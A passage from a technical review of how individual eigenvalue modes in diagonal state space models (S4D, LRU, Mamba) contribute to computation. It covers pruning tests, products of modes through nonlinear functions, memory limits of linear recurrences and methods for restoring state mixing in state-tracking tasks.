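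In the last column, a model with half its state predicts better than the full one because the selector sees the text being scored, including tokens the model has yet to predict. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each passage and scored only the second half, the advantage over the full model disappeared. For the 130M model, this realistic selector gave a perplexity of 11.69, compared with 10.37 for the full model, 12.19 for the fixed choice and 10.14 for the selector that sees everything. The realistic selector achieved a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed choice in the 130M model and 18% in the 790M model.

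Choosing one set of modes for each kind of text achieved only 2–6% of the gain, even though a linear classifier could identify the kind of text from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy. Knowing the kind of text therefore does little to predict which modes will matter for the next passage.

All the modes in these models decay without oscillating, so the study did not test whether rotating modes have stable roles. In S4D and the LRU, B and C are fixed, which removes the main cause Bhattacharya identified. The importance of their modes can still change with the input, as the constant and alternating inputs above showed.

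### Testing a claim about one mode

Pruning experiments delete many modes at once and usually report one overall score. They show how much of its state a network can do without on a given task. To show what a particular mode does, an experiment has to be more specific about which modes it removes and which effects it measures.

One of the four modes listed earlier has a period of 0.5 seconds and a half-life of 1.39 seconds. If the network uses it to detect a 2 Hz rhythm, deleting it should cause more errors on recordings that contain the rhythm than on recordings that don't. Because the mode's response builds up slowly, the increase in errors should be small at first and grow over the first few seconds. Deleting another mode with the same output energy but a different frequency should not produce this pattern. Without that control, the extra errors might only mean that any disturbance of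 that size disrupts the later layers.

Removing a mode may have no effect because the network has the same information in another layer, or because the task doesn't need the mode. When Bhattacharya removed a fixed half of the 790M Mamba model's state, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, fell from 63% to 41%. The same deletion made almost no difference on two question-answering tests that depend less on distant context.

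## How the readout and nonlinear layers combine the modes

The modes of a time-invariant layer are independent only inside the recurrence. The readout C adds them, the nonlinear function after the layer multiplies them together, and the next layer receives the result. A deep network can therefore compute functions that no single mode could compute alone.

### Squaring a sum of two modes

Suppose two modes produce waves of 15 Hz and 20 Hz, and the readout adds them:

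y = cos(2π·15t) + cos(2π·20t)

Since 2 cos a cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b), squaring gives

y² = 1 + cos(2π·5t) + cos(2π·35t) + ½ cos(2π·30t) + ½ cos(2π·40t).

Multiplying the two modes produces the 5 Hz and 35 Hz waves, at the difference and sum of their frequencies. Neither mode oscillates at 5 Hz, but deleting either one removes the 5 Hz wave. The new frequencies can also alias. At 60 samples per second, the 40 Hz term looks like another 20 Hz wave.

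Fading modes behave similarly once the input stops. At each step, the product x₁x₂ is multiplied by λ₁λ₂, and x₁x̄₂ by λ₁λ̄₂, so the decay rates add and the angles add or subtract. Two modes with half-lives of 139 steps have products with half-lives of about 70. While input is still arriving, the product x₁x₂ follows a different rule:

new x₁x₂ = λ₁λ₂ x₁x₂ + (λ₁b₂x₁ + λ₂b₁x₂)u + b₁b₂u²

Its value depends on pairs of past inputs, so an ordinary kernel can't describe it.

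Networks rarely use a plain square, but common nonlinear functions contain one. The power series of GELU, which S4D often uses, starts with

GELU(y) = 0.5y + 0.399y² − 0.066y⁴ + ...

The first term is half the sum of the modes, the second contains products of two modes, and the third contains products of four. The gated linear unit in the LRU's blocks also produces pairwise products, because it multiplies one mixture of modes by a function of another.

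These products affect how we should interpret the next layer, because a 5 Hz mode there can respond strongly to data that contain only 15 Hz and 20 Hz waves. A slow mode that doesn't rotate can respond to the constant term, which measures how strong the original waves were.

### Products of modes in a small classifier

Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks*, used this kind of expansion to analyse S4D. They first trained it to distinguish 15 Hz waves, 20 Hz waves and pure noise. The waves had random amplitudes and phases, with slightly stronger noise added. Each class had 300 signals of 900 steps.

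Summing |x|² over the whole signal gave an energy for each mode. Only a few of these energies differed clearly between classes, and the energy of mode 101 alone separated all three. In that mode, the 15 Hz and 20 Hz signals clustered at different energies, and the noise had lower energies than both.

A mode can separate inputs by frequency because its response weakens as the input moves away from its own frequency. A weak wave at the mode's frequency can produce the same energy value as a strong wave at another frequency, so how well one energy value separates them also depends on the range of amplitudes in the data.

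The mode's number is hard to reconcile with the paper's settings. With Δ = 0.01, mode 101 of S4D-Lin turns by 1.01π per step, so its frequency is about half the sampling rate. That frequency would lie between 15 and 20 Hz only if the signals had about 30 to 40 samples per second, which is barely enough to represent a 20 Hz wave. The default state size of 64 is also too small to include a mode 101.

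Shikder and colleagues kept the eigenvalues fixed and trained only the readouts, so the network didn't learn this frequency from the data. The experiment supports one of the three claims that "interpretable" can stand for, a match with the data, but it doesn't show that removing the mode would change the network's decisions.

The network needs a nonlinear function to turn the size of an oscillation into a useful score. With random phases, a wave and its upside-down copy are equally likely, so any weighted sum of the mode's values averages to about zero in every class. Shikder and colleagues also say the linear dynamics are enough for this task, but the energy they measured is a squared quantity, and squaring is a nonlinear operation.

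The second experiment used SelfRegulationSCP1, a dataset of brain signals recorded while people regulated their own brain activity. A model with a single S4D layer assigned each recording to one of two classes. It applied GELU to the layer's output at every step, averaged the results over time and computed a score for each class.

Shikder and colleagues replaced GELU with simpler functions and measured how much of the network's output margin, the difference between the two scores, they could explain:

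| Function after the S4D layer | How modes contribute | Margin explained |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | One at a time | 83% |
| Parabola | Also in pairs | 94% |
| GELU | In all combinations | 100% |

These percentages aren't classification accuracies. They also describe only test recordings that the network classified correctly, because the analysis excluded the others.

The linear part may have little to do with rotating modes. Its time-averaged score is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each input's weight is the kernel summed from lag 0 to the end of the recording. This weight is nearly constant for inputs several half-lives before the end, so oscillations there largely cancel out while slow shifts remain. Much of the 83% could come from these shifts.

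The evidence for pairwise products is more direct. Shikder and colleagues multiplied modes 4 and 8 at every step and averaged the real part of the product over the recording. The averages had different distributions in the two classes, so the product contains information about the class.

Shikder and colleagues' formula for the whole network is exact if it includes all powers, but the number of terms grows quickly. For example, 64 complex modes and their conjugates have 8,256 different pairwise products and about 11.7 million products of four. They suggest that this approach could eventually help people control language models, but the evidence so far comes from small classifiers with fixed eigenvalues.

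### Waves on a ring

Shikder and colleagues also describe S4D's state as waves travelling around a ring of N nodes, with each mode as one wave. To get this picture, they multiply the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues by a Fourier matrix on one side and its inverse on the other. This gives a circulant matrix, in which every node has the same pattern of connections to the nodes around it.

S4D leaves its eigenvectors unspecified, so any other invertible matrix could replace the Fourier matrix without affecting the output, and most of these matrices don't produce a ring.

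Even if we insist on a ring, the waves depend on how we number the modes, although the numbering doesn't change the layer. Take five modes that never fade and that rotate by 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° per step. In this order, they give a ring on which every value moves one node at each step. In the order 0°, 144°, 288°, 72°, 216°, every value moves two nodes, so the wave travels twice as fast. Reversing the order of the four rotating modes makes the wave travel backwards.

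Any set of eigenvalues, including random ones, can be arranged on a ring in this way, so the ring is a choice of coordinates and doesn't show what S4D computes. The ring would mean more if the nodes had real positions, as they do in a physical network. The results on pairwise products don't depend on the ring.

Coupling the state components in a ring wouldn't make the recurrence more expressive either, because the transition matrices would be circulant and the same change of coordinates diagonalises all circulant matrices, as Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed-Point RNNs*.

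### Recalling one input with many modes

Some linear functions also need many modes working together. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025), in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how well a layer with S modes can output the input from K steps ago, when K is larger than S. They count both members of each conjugate pair. For white noise with variance 1, they proved that the mean squared error is at least

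1 − S/(K + 1).

An output of zero has an error of 1. An S4D-Lin channel that stores 32 modes has S = 63, because its mode at frequency zero has no conjugate partner. For an input from 1,000 steps ago, it can therefore remove at most 6.3% of the error.

François and colleagues also constructed a layer that comes close to this limit. Its eigenvalues are

λ_s = exp(−α/K) exp(iπs/K), for s = −T, ..., T,

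where S = 2T + 1, and its mode weights alternate in sign. For five modes and K = 20, the contributions to the kernel are as follows, leaving out the decay and the overall scale:

| Steps since the input | s = 0 | s = ±1 | s = ±2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

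After 20 steps, mode s has turned by πs, which cancels the alternating signs, so all the modes add together. This alignment is how the layer retains the input from 20 steps ago. Deleting the pair s = ±2 lowers the peak from 5 to 3 and widens it from about 10 steps to 17 at half height, so the layer still retains that input but with less precise timing.

This is the uncertainty principle of the title. A small layer can reach far back, but the width of its peak is proportional to K/S, so it returns an average over many neighbouring inputs. The decay mainly suppresses later copies of the peak. With α = 1, the next copy, at 60 steps, is 14% as high. When S is large and K is much larger, this layer removes about half as much of the error as the bound allows. A larger α helps slightly but makes the weights grow exponentially.

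A blurred memory is more useful when the input changes slowly. If the correlation between two inputs is ρ raised to the number of steps between them, the lower bound on the error becomes 1 − 3S/(K(1 − ρ)), or zero if this is negative. At ρ = 0.7, the bound reaches zero when S is a tenth of K, though the actual error may still be large. When François and colleagues trained layers with 128 modes to recall an input from 1,300 steps earlier, evenly spaced starting angles worked better than random ones, and their advantage grew with ρ.

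With α = ½, these eigenvalues equal S4D-Lin's with Δ = 1/K. S4D-Lin with Δ = 0.01 therefore starts with modes suited to recalling inputs from 100 steps ago, although it still has to learn the alternating weights. This gives a reason for S4D-Lin's evenly spaced frequencies that doesn't involve HiPPO.

### Storing a whole sequence

A nonlinear layer can use the modes much more flexibly, by treating them as storage. Suppose two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and input weights of 1 have received two inputs, u₁ and u₂. Their states are

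x₁ = 0.9u₁ + u₂

x₂ = 0.8u₁ + u₂

so a later layer can recover both inputs as u₁ = 10(x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = 9x₂ − 8x₁.

*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* applies the same idea to whole sequences. If N modes have different eigenvalues and nonzero input weights, their states determine any N inputs, because the matrix of powers λ_n^l is invertible. A nonlinear layer that acts on each position separately can then compute the desired output from those inputs. This layer has the same weights at every step but must compute a different function at each one, so the proof adds a mode with λ = 1 and a constant input of 1 to count the steps.

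The paper proves that this combination can approximate any sufficiently smooth rule that computes each output from the inputs so far, on sequences of limited length. Real eigenvalues are enough in principle, but they make decoding very sensitive to errors. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in x₁ causes an error of 0.1 in u₁. With eigenvalues of 1 and −1, the states are u₁ + u₂ and u₂ − u₁, and the same error changes u₁ by only 0.005.

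With real eigenvalues, decoding gets exponentially more sensitive to errors as N grows. With N complex eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle, the states are a Fourier transform of the last N inputs, so decoding doesn't amplify errors relative to the size of the signal. Greater sensitivity also makes the decoding map harder for the later layer to compute, because the number of hidden units the proof requires grows with the square of the map's largest stretch factor.

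A mode retains old inputs only if its eigenvalue λ is near the unit circle. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and after 784 steps a mode with |λ| = 0.9 retains about 10⁻³⁶ of its size, while a mode with |λ| = 0.999 retains 46%. In one experiment, reconstruction from the final state recovered only the most recent pixels when eigenvalues were drawn from the whole unit disk, but recovered the whole image when all eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99.

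Real data usually need fewer modes than steps, because their values are partly predictable from one another. If all possible inputs are combinations of P fixed patterns, P modes can be enough. After training, 256 modes were enough to reconstruct the digits and 1,024-pixel Pathfinder images almost perfectly.

The proof doesn't give any mode a particular role, and random eigenvalues work as long as they are distinct and decoding is accurate enough. A network could therefore solve a task using modes whose half-lives and periods are unrelated to the task, with the nonlinear layer doing the task-specific computation. This may partly explain why S4D can classify images well with frozen eigenvalues.

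### The cost of keeping modes separate

Almost any fixed transition matrix can be diagonalised, so keeping the modes separate is a real restriction only in layers whose matrix depends on the input, as *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) points out.

A change of coordinates can hide the mixing in such a layer, as *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* shows. If all the matrices are invertible, set z_k = (A_k ... A_1)⁻¹x_k. The update becomes

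z_k = z_{k−1} + (A_k ... A_1)⁻¹B_k u_k,

in which no coordinate affects another. But the input weights now depend on the entire sequence so far, so the layer would have to multiply the full matrices just to compute them.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* examines the limits of diagonal layers using tasks in which a network must track a series of reversible operations. With finite precision, a single diagonal layer can do this for sequences of any length only if the order of the operations doesn't matter. For example, it can count modulo 60, but it can't track arbitrary rearrangements of three objects.

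Two layers can track rearrangements of three objects, each of which combines an optional swap with a rotation of all three. The first layer holds +1 or −1 and changes sign at every swap. The second holds a point on a circle and turns it by 120° for each rotation, forwards if the first layer holds +1 and backwards if it holds −1. A rotation followed by a swap leaves the layers at −1 and 120°, while a swap followed by a rotation leaves them at −1 and −120°. The two orders therefore produce different states even though neither layer mixes its coordinates, but the second layer's angle can only be interpreted together with the first layer's sign.

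More layers extend this to some harder tasks, but no fixed number is enough to track rearrangements of five objects. Two-layer diagonal networks are also hard to train. After training on sequences of up to 60 operations, none reached 90% accuracy on the three-object task for sequences of 100 or more, while an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network was still above 90% at 1,000. One of the diagonal networks learned the task when its training started close to the solution described above.

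### Restoring the mixing

Mixing the modes doesn't help if the eigenvalues are unsuitable. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a finite-precision linear recurrence whose eigenvalues are all positive can't track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, even if its matrices are full. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues.

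Movahedi and colleagues get the effect of a full matrix by running a diagonal recurrence repeatedly. They write the full matrix as Q_k⁻¹Λ_k, where Λ_k is diagonal and Q_k mixes the coordinates. Each round uses the states from the previous one:

new x_k = Λ_k (new x_{k−1}) + Q_k B_k u_k + (I − Q_k)(old x_k)

When another round no longer changes the states, the old and new x_k are equal. Subtracting x_k from both sides and multiplying by Q_k⁻¹ then gives

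x_k = Q_k⁻¹Λ_k x_{k−1} + B_k u_k,

which is the recurrence with the full matrix. The modes are separate within each round, so a parallel scan can compute it, but the rounds have to run one after another.

Movahedi and colleagues trained a one-layer version of Mamba with this method on sequences of 16 rearrangements of five objects. It learned the task and, with enough rounds, handled longer sequences, while two-layer Mamba and Mamba-2 networks failed even at length 16. On modular arithmetic with brackets, a two-layer version scored 0.28 and the best earlier model scored 0.20, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

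*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) instead divides the state into small blocks and mixes all the coordinates within each block. The layer computes the entries of each block's mixing matrix from the current input. It scales each row so that the absolute values of its entries and input weight add up to 1, which keeps the state bounded.

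A block of size 5 can represent any rearrangement of five objects directly, as a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. Accuracy on that task rose steadily with block size:

| Block size | Accuracy, five objects |
|---|---|
| 1 (diagonal) | 21.5% |
| 2 | 33.8% |
| 3 | 48.4% |
| 4 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 100% |

A second design computes each coordinate from its own last five values, which also allows negative and complex eigenvalues. It reached only 37.7%, so the layer needs both these eigenvalues and a suitable way to mix different coordinates.

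Merging two steps in a parallel scan takes on the order of m³ operations for a block of size m, but small blocks are practical. For models with about a million parameters and sequences of 4,096 steps, a training step took 4.0 ms with a diagonal matrix, 4.5 ms with blocks of size 4 and 6.4 ms with blocks of size 8. Blocks are harder to interpret than modes because their eigenvectors can change with every token, so a coordinate inside a block generally has no half-life or period of its own.

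The benefits for language were modest. In models with about 210 million parameters, blocks of size 2 lowered perplexity from 20.7 to 19.8, and blocks of size 8 lowered it only to 20.5. Mamba-2 reached 18.7 without mixing its coordinates, and DeltaNet, which does mix them, reached 16.6. Dubinin and colleagues argue that predicting web text mostly rewards finding earlier information and rarely requires tracking a changing state. The results for an LSTM support this, since it solved the five-object task perfectly but had the worst perplexity, 31.6.
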